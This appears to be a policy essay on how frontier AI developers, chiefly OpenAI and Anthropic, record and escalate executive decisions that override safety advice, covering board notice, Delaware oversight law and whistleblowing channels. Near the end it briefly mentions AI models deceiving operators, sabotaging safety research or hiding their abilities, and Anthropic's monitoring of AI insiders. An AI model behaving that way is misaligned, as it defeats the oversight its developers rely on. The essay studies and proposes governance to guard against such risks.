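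The rewrite of the Preparedness Framework that OpenAI announced in August 2026 could fix this, but it doesn't seem to have appeared by mid-November. OpenAI's *Safety* news page lists no new version among its posts from 7 October to 9 November. The changes OpenAI described in August mostly concern control of the models and don't cover how executives should treat advice. They include closer monitoring of what models do, more alignment research and tighter limits on what models can access, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*.

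The delay matters because a model reached Critical cyber capabilities before OpenAI had updated its 2025 framework. That framework required OpenAI to halt development of such a model until the company had specified adequate safeguards, and OpenAI had expected to update it before any model reached that level. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. The announcement still applied the existing framework and set out the required safeguards itself. If a member of the SAG had argued for waiting until the new framework was ready, no published rule would have required anyone to reply. It is not known whether any member did.

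OpenAI may soon document more about its training. OpenAI's paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally, this would be a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. In September, OpenAI called this an aspiration and was still working on a framework to codify it. By November, it listed safety cases among the processes it had introduced.

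A safety case would put a written argument on record at a stage where the current rules require little. But people write safety cases to show that going ahead is safe, so they don't naturally include objections that were rejected. Safety engineers partly address this by listing "defeaters", doubts that would undermine the argument if they were right, and answering each one. OpenAI's new framework would solve most of the problem if it required this and required the list to include the SAG's objections under the group's name.

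### Anthropic's two systems

OpenAI took the idea of paired capability and safeguards reports from Anthropic, which it credits in a footnote to its Preparedness Framework. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in force from May 2025 to February 2026, Anthropic had to make a written case about a particular model, showing either that the model was far enough from the thresholds for dangerous capabilities or that a stronger set of protections, called ASL-3, was in place.

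The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) made the final decision together. If they decided to deploy, they first had to send the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust their decision, the underlying report, and any internal and external feedback. Unlike OpenAI's process, this one included internal feedback, so a safety researcher who thought the report was too optimistic could have had that opinion sent with it. Still, the two executives didn't have to respond to the feedback, and Anthropic sought much of it to improve its methods.

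There is some evidence that the internal file could include unwelcome facts. When Anthropic admitted in 2024 that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, it said its internal Capability Report had disclosed this. But it is much easier to record a limitation of the tests than to record that the head of testing thinks the company should wait.

Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy changed the main document from a case about one model to a Risk Report about all of them. In version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026, Anthropic says the reports will explain its reasoning on whether the benefits to the world justify the risks of training or deploying its models. That question is broader and more honest than the one in version 2.2, but an argument about whether to release a particular model in a particular week can get lost in an overall assessment.

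Anthropic describes the governance commitments in version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy as similar to those in the previous version. Its notes on the changes from version 3.0 to 3.3 mention outside review of Risk Reports, regular briefings for the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and a way for employees to ask informally about possible violations. They don't mention any duty to record or answer staff disagreement with a Risk Report. Outside reviewers could help by asking staff about disagreements, but they would have to know what to ask.

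In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out was getting harder and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like. To its credit, it published a separate report on the risk of sabotage by the model instead of relying on those assessments alone. When a judgment is that subjective, informed employees will probably disagree about it, and a published sentence beginning "Our determination is" gives the company's conclusion without showing how much they disagreed.

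Anthropic also plans to log all critical activity in its AI development and to have AI search the logs for security threats and for worrying behaviour by insiders, both human and AI. Such logs would help reconstruct who launched a training run and when, but not why an executive overrode a warning about it, unless someone had recorded the reason.

### Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

The other large developers' frameworks are mostly less specific about individual decisions. The table uses the versions published in 2025, and none of them appears to require leaders to respond to safety advice they reject. These frameworks change often. For example, the Future of Life Institute credits Google DeepMind with an update that added manipulation and misalignment to its framework.

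| Framework | Who decides | Nearest thing to an override record |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | A corporate governance body, such as the company's AGI Safety Council | The safety case that this body must find adequate before general release |
| Meta, Frontier AI Framework | A leadership team, which can approve release, ask for more testing or require more protections | The assessment of remaining risk that the team reviews |
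| Microsoft, Frontier Governance Framework | The executives responsible for AI governance, or their delegates | Documentation of the model's capabilities and protections |
| xAI, Risk Management Framework | Not clearly specified | A plan to name a "risk owner" for each main area of risk |

At Google DeepMind, the council that examines the safety case also decides whether it is good enough. An override would have to come from someone more senior, and the framework doesn't describe how that would happen or what that person would have to write down.

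### The override record, field by field

A complete record needs seven fields. The table shows them filled in for the six-week example, with invented dates and details, and compares each with the closest rule at OpenAI or Anthropic.

| Field | Entry in the six-week example | Nearest current rule |
|---|---|---|
| The advice, in the adviser's own words | "Wait six weeks. We have tested the filters against known attacks only. I can't tell you that they would stop a skilled attacker with a new one." | OpenAI documents the SAG's decision and reasoning. Anthropic's version 2.2 passed on internal feedback. |
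| The decision | Release to all users on 1 June, as planned. | Both companies have a decision-maker, but OpenAI sets no form for the decision. |
| Reasons that answer the advice | "I accept that new attacks are untested. Nothing has got through so far, we monitor use for weapons questions, and we can withdraw the model within an hour. I don't think six weeks of exposure justifies the delay." | None. OpenAI's governance framework requires reasons why the risk is acceptable. |
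| The accountable person | The chief executive, by name. | OpenAI gives the decision to the chief executive or a designee, with no duty to record which of them made it. |
| Conditions that would reverse the decision | Withdraw the model if any tester gets usable weapons instructions past the filters. | OpenAI's governance framework requires conditions under which the justification may fail. |
| Review date | 13 July, when the tests should be complete. | OpenAI's six-monthly check, or Anthropic's next Risk Report. |
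| Time of writing | 29 May, three days before release. Later additions carry their own dates. | None tied to the decision. |

Current policies cover the safety advice itself and the conditions for reversing the decision best. They don't cover how the executive's reasons respond to the advice or when the record is written, and they are vague about who made the decision.

The record should contain the adviser's own words because a paraphrase can remove the warning. In the example, an executive could fairly summarize the safety lead's advice as "The safety team raised some remaining testing considerations," which would not alarm a reader. The adviser should also file the advice before discussing it with the chief executive. Otherwise the chief executive could persuade the safety lead in a long meeting to ask for one week instead of six, and the record would show only the request for one week.

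The stated reasons don't answer the safety advice if the chief executive could have written the same paragraph had the safety lead agreed with the release. "We have strong safeguards and are committed to safety" fails this test. The entry in the table passes because the chief executive concedes the point about new attacks and then argues that the risk is worth taking anyway. The safety lead might reply that an hour is long enough for someone to copy the instructions, and the company can debate that objection before the release.

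A reversal condition is only useful if the company can still reverse its decision. The company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but if it has published the model's weights (the numbers that make the model work), other people will have copies that it can't withdraw. A company overriding advice against publishing weights should write "none" in the field for reversal conditions, which might make the executive hesitate.

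Executives should write down their reasons when they make the decision, because reasons written later may be excuses. OpenAI's account of the update that made ChatGPT flatter users came too late to rule that out. Executives should also keep the record in a system that shows later edits. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework already lists an uneditable log as a possible safeguard for AI agents, and a similar log could hold executives' reasons.

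Many disagreements end in a compromise. If the chief executive waits two weeks instead of the recommended six, he or she should record that the delay was four weeks shorter than advised. Otherwise, any leader could avoid the paperwork by granting a token delay. If there was no advice, the form should include an entry such as "none sought, because the legal department considers this model exempt", with the legal opinion attached. Such an entry would have covered the disputed exemption for GPT-4 Turbo.

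A company has good reason to put the technical details of such a record in a restricted annex, because they describe an untested weakness in a model that is about to go on sale, and an attacker could use them. That risk doesn't justify restricting the fact that the safety lead wanted six weeks. Workload is a weaker objection to keeping the record, because a record like the one in the table fits on a page, and the adviser and the chief executive should have done most of the work already.

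### How a truthful justification leaves out the disagreement

Suppose the company in the example had to write only a justification for accepting the model's risks. It might write that the filters stopped every attack in testing, that work on new kinds of attack continues, that staff monitor use and can withdraw the model quickly, and that the remaining risk is therefore acceptable. The factual statements would all be true, and the safety lead could agree with everything except the conclusion.

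The justification is complete by its own standard, because an argument about a model can be complete without naming the people who assessed the model and disagreed. The safety lead's advice has also been reworded from "Don't release until we have tested this" to "work on new kinds of attack continues", which sounds like diligence.

A record that describes the filters' limitation should also say that the person in charge of testing wouldn't approve the release. A reader who can evaluate the filters may not need to know who objected, but most readers can't evaluate them. Directors and officials can't rerun the tests, so the refusal is some of the best evidence they have. The adviser may have been overcautious or wrong, and the refusal doesn't settle whether the release was reckless, but it gives them a place to start asking questions.

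Leaving out the adviser's recommendation does more harm when executives override safety advice repeatedly, because a series of plausible justifications would hide the pattern. Executives could fix this by writing one sentence on what the adviser recommended, what they did instead and why. OpenAI could add that sentence to the justification its governance framework already requires.

### Proposals for risk owners and decision records

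Nobody seems to have proposed exactly this record for AI companies, but people have proposed most of its parts. The parts about responsibility come mostly from conventional risk management, which *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes as a useful framework for identifying, analysing and mitigating safety risks. Conventional risk management usually gives each major risk an owner, who has the authority to manage it and must account for it.

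Jonas Schuett applied a version of this to AI developers in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2023). In his model, the managers who build and release the models own the risks, a separate risk function advises and challenges them, and internal auditors check both. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), by Campos and colleagues, also combines risk owners with people whose job is to challenge them. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, companies should assign ownership of severe risks to the executives who run the activities that create them, such as research or product development.

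When a decision has an owner, it is harder for the company to attribute it to "we". But without a record, an investigator can question the owner and still have no reliable evidence of what that person knew at the time. Proposals on ownership also tend to assume that the challenge function will challenge decisions, and they include less about what the owner must write down after hearing a challenge and going ahead anyway.

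The Future of Life Institute recommends measurable thresholds that outsiders can enforce, and a commitment to notify the authorities when a model crosses one. Measurable thresholds would leave executives less to argue about, so there would be fewer overrides to record. But the dispute in the six-week example would still arise, because the safety lead objects that the measurements aren't finished.

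The most practical model for an override record may come from software engineering. In 2011 the programmer Michael Nygard proposed that teams keep a short note, called an architecture decision record, of each important design decision, covering its context, the decision itself, its status and its consequences. Many engineers now use these notes, so staff at AI companies would find the format familiar. The standard form has no place for objections, so an override record would have to add one. Nygard's rule for reversed decisions is also worth copying. The team keeps the old note and marks it as superseded, so that anyone who joins later can see what the team first decided and why it changed its mind.

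## Telling the board or an outside trust

In the six-week example, a one-page record of the chief executive's reasons for rejecting the safety lead's advice goes into the company's files. Only people who work for the chief executive can open them. Sending a copy to the directors, who don't work for the chief executive, gives it to people who can question the decision, change it, or replace the chief executive. The directors also can't say later that nobody told them, which can matter in court.

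How much such a notice achieves depends largely on when it arrives. If directors get it on 29 May, three days before the release, they can call the safety lead, hear why the filter tests are unfinished and ask for a delay. In July they can still order the company to withdraw the model, but by then customers will have built products on it, and anyone who wanted weapons instructions will have had weeks to look for them. The directors would also be reversing a launch that appears to have gone well.

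If a board gets information only by asking, it has to know what to ask for. OpenAI's directors were entitled to ask about the GPT-4 test in India, but nobody had told them it was happening. Under automatic notice, the record of a rejected safety recommendation goes to the board or trust whether or not the chief executive wants it to. People can still avoid the notice, for example by persuading the safety lead to soften the advice so that there is no rejection to report.

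It also matters whether the recipient can stop the release, because a body with that power can act in an afternoon if it is told in time. Otherwise its members can object, commission an outside opinion or resign in protest, but these steps are slow compared with a launch.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can ask for reports and review decisions, and the full board can reverse those decisions. But OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework does not require that the committee automatically receive the recommendations that leadership rejects. If a severe risk develops quickly, the framework says the advisory group's chair should coordinate an immediate response with leadership, but this emergency procedure does not mention the committee.

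The committee gets some information without asking. When Sam Altman left it in September 2024, OpenAI said that leadership would brief the committee on the safety evaluations for major releases. Such a briefing might well mention that the advisers wanted a delay. But the leaders who rejected the advice, or their staff, would give the briefing, and they could describe the test results accurately without mentioning the recommendation. It is also unclear whether the briefings cover training decisions or models that only employees use.

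One extra sentence in the framework would close most of this gap. It could require the advisory group's chair to send the committee any recommendation that leadership rejects or weakens, before the decision takes effect. The chair would be better placed to do this than the chief executive, because the chair has no decision to defend, although leadership appoints the chair too.

### What the attorneys general obtained

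The committee's power to act is much clearer than its right to be informed. In an update for the Paris AI summit in February, OpenAI (2025) wrote that the committee could delay a release until safety concerns were resolved. The attorneys general of Delaware and California later obtained firmer commitments while reviewing OpenAI's restructuring. Both offices were involved because OpenAI's parent is a Delaware nonprofit with assets in California. In October 2025, each agreed, with conditions, not to object to the restructuring.

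According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the committee can require protective measures "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even where OpenAI's risk thresholds would permit the release. This matters because most overrides would probably comply with company policy. If the chief executive in the six-week example ran OpenAI, it wouldn't be enough to tell the committee that the framework allowed the release.

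Under the memorandum that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI, the nonprofit and the for-profit company it controls were also to sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. It is unclear whether this means the company needs the committee's consent before a release. The wording suggests that it does, but the memorandum also describes the right as consistent with existing practice, and the existing framework provides for review after leadership decides. This is hard for outsiders to resolve because OpenAI had to give the contract to the attorney general but the memorandum doesn't require it to publish the contract. The committee's power over training is also less clear than its power over releases. It oversees model development as well as deployment, but halting a release is the only stoppage that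 either state's terms spell out.

The closest thing to automatic notice in the agreements is a set of rights for the committee's chair, Zico Kolter. He sits on the nonprofit's board, not the company's, but he can attend all meetings of the company's board and its committees. He also receives whatever the company's directors regularly receive, plus anything else they are given about safety and security. He would learn of an override this way only if executives told those directors about it.

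The California Attorney General's memorandum also requires the company's directors and the committee's members to consider only OpenAI's mission, and not stockholders' financial interests, on safety and security issues. This rule doesn't obviously cover a chief executive who is deciding on a launch as a manager rather than as a director. So a chief executive might count the revenue lost in a six-week delay as a reason against it, but the committee could not. This difference may be the best argument for sending rejected advice to the committee automatically, though OpenAI could respond that revenue pays for the mission.

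The attorney general can also check on some of this. OpenAI must give the attorney general advance notice of material changes to the committee's authority, and its senior executives must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter. Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. OpenAI doesn't have to report overrides at the quarterly meetings, but the office could ask to put them on the agenda.

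Critics disagreed about how much this achieved. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) called the outcome a "substantial improvement" on the original plan and listed the power to halt a release among the most important gains, but maintained that the restructuring contradicted OpenAI's charitable mission. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quoted Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen as saying that the nonprofit's control "is illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the for-profit business.

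Weissman's objection is hard to test. In November 2025 Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press whether the committee had ever halted a release or demanded changes to one, citing confidentiality. The sceptics' case was partly supported by the overlap between the two boards, which had the same members apart from Kolter when the restructuring closed, so the nonprofit's directors were mostly supervising themselves. OpenAI agreed that within a year at least two people, including Kolter, would sit on the nonprofit's board but not the company's.

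### Anthropic's board and its trust

Anthropic's rules used to guarantee that the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) were told of each deployment decision before launch. Under version 2.2 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, they automatically received the decision and the staff feedback on it. But the policy set no minimum period between the notice and the launch, and it didn't give the trust the power to object.

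Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy changed when the board and the trust are notified. Under version 3.4, the chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) first approve a Risk Report, then "promptly" share it with both, along with their decisions and the internal feedback. The bigger change is that they now get notice with a report that appears every three to six months, rather than with each decision to proceed.

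If Anthropic releases a much more capable model two months before its next Risk Report, it has to publish an analysis of that model's risks, but the policy doesn't describe any step in which the directors and trustees first see the decision and the staff's objections. For certain models that Anthropic uses only internally, the next Risk Report reviews how the company decided to deploy them and whether the decision still seems reasonable. Anthropic's directors presumably hear about every major launch, but the policy no longer guarantees it.

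The board and the trust both have to approve Anthropic's Risk Report only when the company judges the industry-wide risk to be high and the marginal-risk argument "plays a major role" in its decision to go ahead. If it judges the risk to be high and relies even partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, the report must compare Anthropic's models and protections with competitors', explain how the comparison affected the decision, and describe what the company did to alert the public and encourage regulation.

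The policy makes the RSO responsible for judgment calls about its interpretation, which would include whether the role was major. The RSO is also one of the two executives whose decision would stand if the role was minor. In the six-week example, a chief executive who wrote "a rival's model already gives this help, with weaker filters" might need the consent of both bodies, while one who wrote "our monitoring makes the risk acceptable" would not, even if the rival's model was the real reason for the decision. The trustees would see the report afterwards and could dispute the executives' classification.

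In version 3.2, which took effect on 29 April 2026, Anthropic gave the trust regular briefings. These cover plans as well as events, including model training, so the trustees could learn about a contentious training run before it starts. The new version also lets the trust request an outside review, public or private, of all or part of a Risk Report, and requires Anthropic to get the trust's approval for the choice of reviewers.

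Outside review could help the trustees a good deal, because they otherwise depend on what management tells them. Anthropic requires reviewers to have expertise in testing for dangerous capabilities, and to have no financial interest in the company or close personal relationships with its staff. The reviewers see a nearly unredacted report and must say where they disagree with it.

The trustees might have to vote on a marginal-risk case weeks before the reviewers finish. Reviewers receive the report within a week of it going to the board and the trust, and Anthropic asks for their comments within 30 days. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews completed before the vote and may later require this.

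| Arrangement | When the higher body hears | What prompts the notice | Can it stop the release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's SSC | No fixed time for an override | The committee's own request, or a briefing on a major release | Yes, even if the thresholds permit release |
| Anthropic, version 2.2 | Before the company proceeds | Each decision to proceed | The board could, under its general authority; the trust could not |
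| Anthropic, version 3.4, ordinary case | After executives approve the Risk Report | Each Risk Report | As under version 2.2 |
| Anthropic, version 3.4, marginal risk plays a major role | Before final approval of the Risk Report, though the models may already be in use | The executives' view that the role was major | Both bodies can withhold approval |

OpenAI's committee can stop almost any release but might not hear about the advice against it. Anthropic's trust is now better assured of getting information, though often late, but it can rarely stop anything directly.

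### The dispute over the trust

The LTBT holds a special class of shares that lets it appoint directors and entitles it to notice of certain actions that could significantly alter the company.

In the best-known criticism, Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes about AI companies' safety commitments, argued in 2024 that the trust might be powerless. Anthropic had disclosed that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent, but it hadn't said how large. If a few investors held enough votes, they could rewrite the arrangement during the kind of dispute it was meant for. The trust was also slow at first to use its main power. It appointed Jay Kreps to the board in May 2024 and Reed Hastings a year later.

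Anthropic has called the trust an experiment, and it defends the stockholders' power as a safeguard in case the experiment goes wrong. The concern is reasonable, because trustees who could never be removed or restrained might steer the company badly. A supermajority is also harder to assemble than an ordinary majority, and investors who stripped the trust of its powers during a safety dispute would attract a lot of attention.

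Under Anthropic's current Responsible Scaling Policy, the board approves changes to the policy "in consultation with the LTBT". The trustees therefore can't veto an amendment that removes their right to approve marginal-risk reports or their power to request an outside review.

If that happened, their remedy would be to appoint different directors. A board majority gives them more power than anything in the policy, because directors can dismiss the chief executive, but using that power takes months. The dispute in the six-week example would be over long before then. The trust is a plausible check on who runs Anthropic over several years, but a weak check on any particular release, except in the marginal-risk case. It has not opposed a release in any publicly known case.

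### What a warning does to a director's legal position

Notifying the board also has a legal effect, whatever the company's policy. Anthropic and OpenAI's for-profit arm are both Delaware public benefit corporations (for-profit companies with a stated public purpose), and Delaware courts hold directors responsible for overseeing their companies.

The duty takes its name from the 1996 Caremark case, about a healthcare company that paid roughly $250 million after investigations into illegal payments to doctors. Chancellor William Allen wrote that directors must try in good faith to make sure the company has a system for reporting problems to them. In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), the Delaware Supreme Court gave the test its current form. Directors are liable if they utterly fail to set up such a system, or set one up and then consciously fail to monitor it. In either case, the plaintiff must show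 that the directors knew they were neglecting their duty. The court treated this as disloyalty, which matters because a Delaware company can excuse its directors from paying damages for carelessness but not for disloyalty.

For two decades hardly any of these claims got past the first stage. Then in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) the Delaware Supreme Court revived a suit against the directors of Blue Bell Creameries, whose ice cream had caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. According to the complaint, managers had received reports of contamination for years, but the board had no food safety committee, no rule requiring managers to pass such reports on, and no record of regularly discussing food safety. The company pointed to its manuals and government inspections. The court replied, in effect, that these were management's systems, and that the board needed its own system to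 monitor a risk that was "mission critical" to a company that made only ice cream.

The parallel with AI companies isn't exact, but it is close enough to worry a careful director. For a company whose main product is a powerful model, the safety of that model is a mission-critical risk. Candid safety reports in the company's files wouldn't protect its directors if those reports never reached them.

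The 2021 Boeing decision followed two crashes of the 737 MAX that killed 346 people. Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn allowed stockholders' claims against the directors to proceed on both parts of the test. The stockholders alleged that the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety and no means of receiving employees' safety complaints, and that after the first crash the directors treated reports about the aircraft's flaws mainly as a public relations problem. The parties settled for $237.5 million, which insurers paid.

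An override notice is most relevant to the second part of the test, where the argument is usually about what the directors knew. Without a record, the plaintiff has to infer their knowledge from scattered evidence, and the directors can say that they trusted management. The page from the six-week example would largely settle the question. It is dated and quotes the safety lead saying that the filters are untested against new attacks, and the board's own papers would show when it arrived. A director who read it and did nothing could not claim ignorance and would have to explain the failure to act. In the Clovis Oncology case of 2019, a Delaware court let a claim proceed partly because the board had received reports indicating that the company was overstating its drug trial results.

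Stockholders considering a lawsuit are also much more likely to obtain a safety objection if it is in the board's papers than if it is only in a safety team's folder. Stockholders with a proper purpose can inspect certain company records before suing, but amendments that Delaware passed in 2025 mostly limit them to formal documents such as board minutes and the materials behind board decisions.

In a January 2023 ruling in a case about McDonald's, Vice Chancellor Travis Laster held that officers also have a duty of oversight. Stockholders had accused the company's head of human resources, David Fairhurst, of ignoring signs of widespread sexual harassment. He ruled that officers must make a good-faith effort to gather information within their own areas and report serious warning signs upward.

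If Laster's ruling applies to a senior officer in charge of model safety, that officer might have to tell the board about grave danger even if company policy leaves the matter to the chief executive. The law would then require some of the automatic notice that OpenAI's framework lacks. But no court has applied the ruling to an AI company, and many safety leads are too junior to count as officers.

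### Why such claims rarely succeed

Allen himself called this "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff, and courts still dismiss most of these claims before anyone has to hand over evidence in discovery. The Blue Bell and Boeing rulings only allowed the suits to continue, and no court found either board liable after a trial.

Directors can usually avoid liability by responding to a warning, even if their response is wrong. About five weeks after the ruling about Fairhurst, Laster dismissed the claims against McDonald's directors because the record showed they had taken steps to deal with the harassment. An AI company's board that received the six-week page, questioned both sides for an hour, recorded its reasons in the minutes and let the release go ahead would very probably avoid liability too, even if the model later caused a disaster. The law therefore gives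 directors a much stronger reason to discuss an override than to stop it.

Delaware courts have also been reluctant to hold directors liable for failing to oversee ordinary business risk, as opposed to violations of the law. They dismissed such claims over Citigroup's subprime losses in 2009, and in 2022 over the cyberattack on the software company SolarWinds, where the plaintiffs hadn't shown that the directors let the company break the law. Because rejecting a safety recommendation is usually legal, this reluctance is an obstacle to holding directors liable for allowing it. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act reduces the obstacle by requiring large developers to follow their published frameworks. A director who knowingly let the company breach its framework would face a greater risk of liability than one who tolerated an authorised override.

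The remedy doesn't fit AI risks very well either. These suits recover the company's own losses, so if the model in the six-week example does no damage, there is nothing to recover, however reckless the decision was. If it does great damage, the money goes to the company, not to the people the model hurt. Stockholders normally also have to convince the court that the current board is too compromised to decide whether to sue.

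OpenAI's SSC belongs to the nonprofit, which has no stockholders. Private investors can sue over the conduct of the company's board, but the Delaware Department of Justice says the state's attorney general represents the nonprofit's beneficiaries, in this case all of humanity. If the committee ignored a warning, the attorney general would be the most likely person to take its members to court, and would first have to find out that the warning existed.

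## Reports that a company has broken its own safety policy

Executives who reject a safety recommendation have little reason to tell their directors, but an employee who knows about the decision could. OpenAI and Anthropic both have channels for staff to report breaches of the company's safety policy, and these reports can reach directors without the chief executive's agreement. However, the channels exist mainly to catch noncompliance, and a chief executive who overrides safety advice has usually complied with the policy.

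### Filing a report at Anthropic

Suppose an Anthropic engineer finds that the company has switched off a monitoring system that its last Risk Report listed as a protection, and that the new Risk Report doesn't mention the change. Under the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), Anthropic may change its protections between reports, but it has to track and report noteworthy changes, so leaving this one out is a breach if it was noteworthy.

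The engineer can start with an informal question. Anthropic revised its policy on reporting noncompliance in February 2026 and published the new version on 24 March. The new version lets employees ask about a possible violation without alleging one. That probably suits most cases, since many apparent breaches will have an innocent explanation. But the RSP's duties to investigate, document and inform the board apply to reports, and the RSP doesn't mention inquiries. If the engineer gets a reassuring answer and drops the matter, the board may never learn of it.

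The engineer can make a formal report by name or anonymously. The version of the policy that Anthropic published in December 2025 used an outside service, NAVEX, for anonymous reports, according to the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports insiders at AI companies. Anthropic wrote that version for employees and directors, though AIWI thought it also covered research partners and the organisations that test Anthropic's models. It dealt only with breaches of the RSP and left other misconduct to policies that Anthropic hadn't published. Even an anonymous report can make the engineer easy to identify, because if only five people know that the monitoring system is off, the reporter must be one of them.

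At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) receives and handles these reports. The RSO also interprets the policy and approves the company's plans jointly with the chief executive, so a report that a release broke the policy will often concern the RSO's own decision. The current Responsible Scaling Policy therefore requires Anthropic to offer staff at least one other recipient, an executive who doesn't report to the RSO.

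Under the December policy, complaints about the RSO went to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, who sits on the board and is the chief executive's sister. The current RSP requires at least one recipient of such a complaint to be a board member. Amodei would meet that requirement, so the change matters little unless Anthropic chooses a different director.

The rules on informing the board changed more. In December Anthropic promised the directors periodic updates. Since the revision, it must update them every quarter on all reports of potential noncompliance, "whether substantiated or not". If Anthropic confirms a report and finds a material safety risk, it must tell the board promptly and may tell the public. Including unsubstantiated reports is the best part of the new rules, because directors can ask about complaints that management dismissed. The weakness is that the company decides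 whether a risk is material and whether to tell the public.

Anthropic used to share its fully unredacted Risk Reports with all staff who held its regular clearance. Since July 2026 it has had to share them with at least 200 employees, while others with that clearance get a lightly redacted version. Anthropic explained that some information is sensitive enough to restrict internally, especially as the company grows. This is a sensible security measure, but it leaves fewer employees able to spot and report a false statement in the redacted parts.

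About once a year, Anthropic also commissions an outside review of whether it followed the policy's main procedures. A reviewer could find that the board never received the staff feedback on a Risk Report, even if no employee had noticed. But the review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so the reviewer wouldn't judge whether the executives were right to go ahead. Anthropic doesn't promise in the RSP to publish the results.

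### OpenAI's two tracks

Under the noncompliance clause in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, any employee can raise a concern about a potential violation, and the company will "track and appropriately investigate" it and take corrective action if the concern proves correct. The clause does not require anyone to tell the board. It refers employees to a separate document, the Raising Concerns Policy, for the procedure.

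OpenAI first published that policy in October 2024. Earlier that year it had faced criticism for making departing employees sign non-disparagement agreements to keep their vested equity, a requirement it has since dropped, according to The Information. In January 2026, OpenAI replaced the policy with a much longer version that separates misconduct from "AI Safety Concerns" (OpenAI, 2026).

OpenAI investigates reports of intentional violations of its AI safety policies through the same process it uses for reports of fraud and theft. It aims to acknowledge a report within two business days, checks for conflicts of interest, and assigns someone to gather documents and interview the people involved. The person who made the report should hear back within 30 days, and the company may notify the board's Audit Committee.

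But OpenAI also lists noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework as its first example of an AI safety concern, and it handles those concerns differently. The Compliance team consults experts on the subject and asks whether the right people made the decision with enough information. It can close the matter as a business or policy decision that involved the appropriate people, or pass it to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) or the board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC). OpenAI states that this process "is not considered a formal investigation".

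This is hard to reconcile with the Preparedness Framework's promise to investigate, unless "appropriately" allows for something less than an investigation. OpenAI could investigate deliberate breaches and only review accidental ones, but an employee who sees that a Safeguards Report is missing usually can't tell whether somebody left it out on purpose, and finding that out is one of the main reasons to investigate.

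In *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), the nonprofit AIWI called the new version the most comprehensive whistleblowing policy at any frontier AI company. It judged that OpenAI had at least partly adopted 8 of AIWI's 13 recommendations. But it found no commitment to report regularly to the board on how the system was working, no way to appeal, and no direct route to the Safety and Security Committee for an employee who disagrees with the outcome. Anthropic has since promised its board quarterly updates, so its policy, though narrower, is now stronger on board reporting.

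AIWI advises insiders to consult an independent lawyer before they use any internal channel for a serious matter. It cites research by Kohn and colleagues that internal whistleblowers account for over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under US federal whistleblower laws. The figure shows that retaliation often follows an internal report, although both companies forbid retaliation. It doesn't show that reporting internally is riskier than going to a regulator, because most employees who report anything probably start inside the company. Both companies also allow employees to go to outside authorities, and some laws give them a channel for doing so.

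### Anthropic's disclosed lapses

The best evidence of what a company does when it finds its own breaches is Anthropic's October 2024 review of its first year under the RSP, which listed four lapses. Some tests finished three days late, and some left out basic techniques. Anthropic had also replaced the placeholder tasks it used to test how well models work on their own, although the old policy could be read as requiring an amendment first. Finally, its tests in one area hadn't been designed to establish the safety margin the old RSP required. That margin was meant to give warning well before a model became dangerous, with room for about a sixfold increase in the effective computing power behind it.

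Anthropic changed the policy in response to three of the four problems. It lengthened the interval between tests, removed the ambiguity about the placeholder tasks, and replaced the sixfold margin with a more general requirement because the science couldn't yet support precise predictions. For the fourth problem, the missing techniques, it changed its practice instead, by tracking such gaps systematically. It concluded from the review that the policy needed more flexibility and that the company needed to track its compliance better.

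None of this looks sinister. The rule that required a prediction nobody can make was a bad one, and outsiders would probably never have learned about the three-day delay on their own. But Anthropic itself identified the lapses, judged that they posed minimal risk and rewrote the rules. That is tolerable for late tests, though it would be much less reassuring if the lapse had been a release that the policy prohibited.

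### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

Outsiders can also allege a breach. The most detailed public example concerns GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released on 5 February 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card*, it was the first model the company treated as having High capability in cybersecurity. OpenAI did so as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model had reached that threshold. Within days the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without safeguards that the company's framework required.

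The Midas Project said the missing safeguards were protections against misalignment, which covers a model deceiving its operators, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI reads the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only when a model has High cyber capability "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction.

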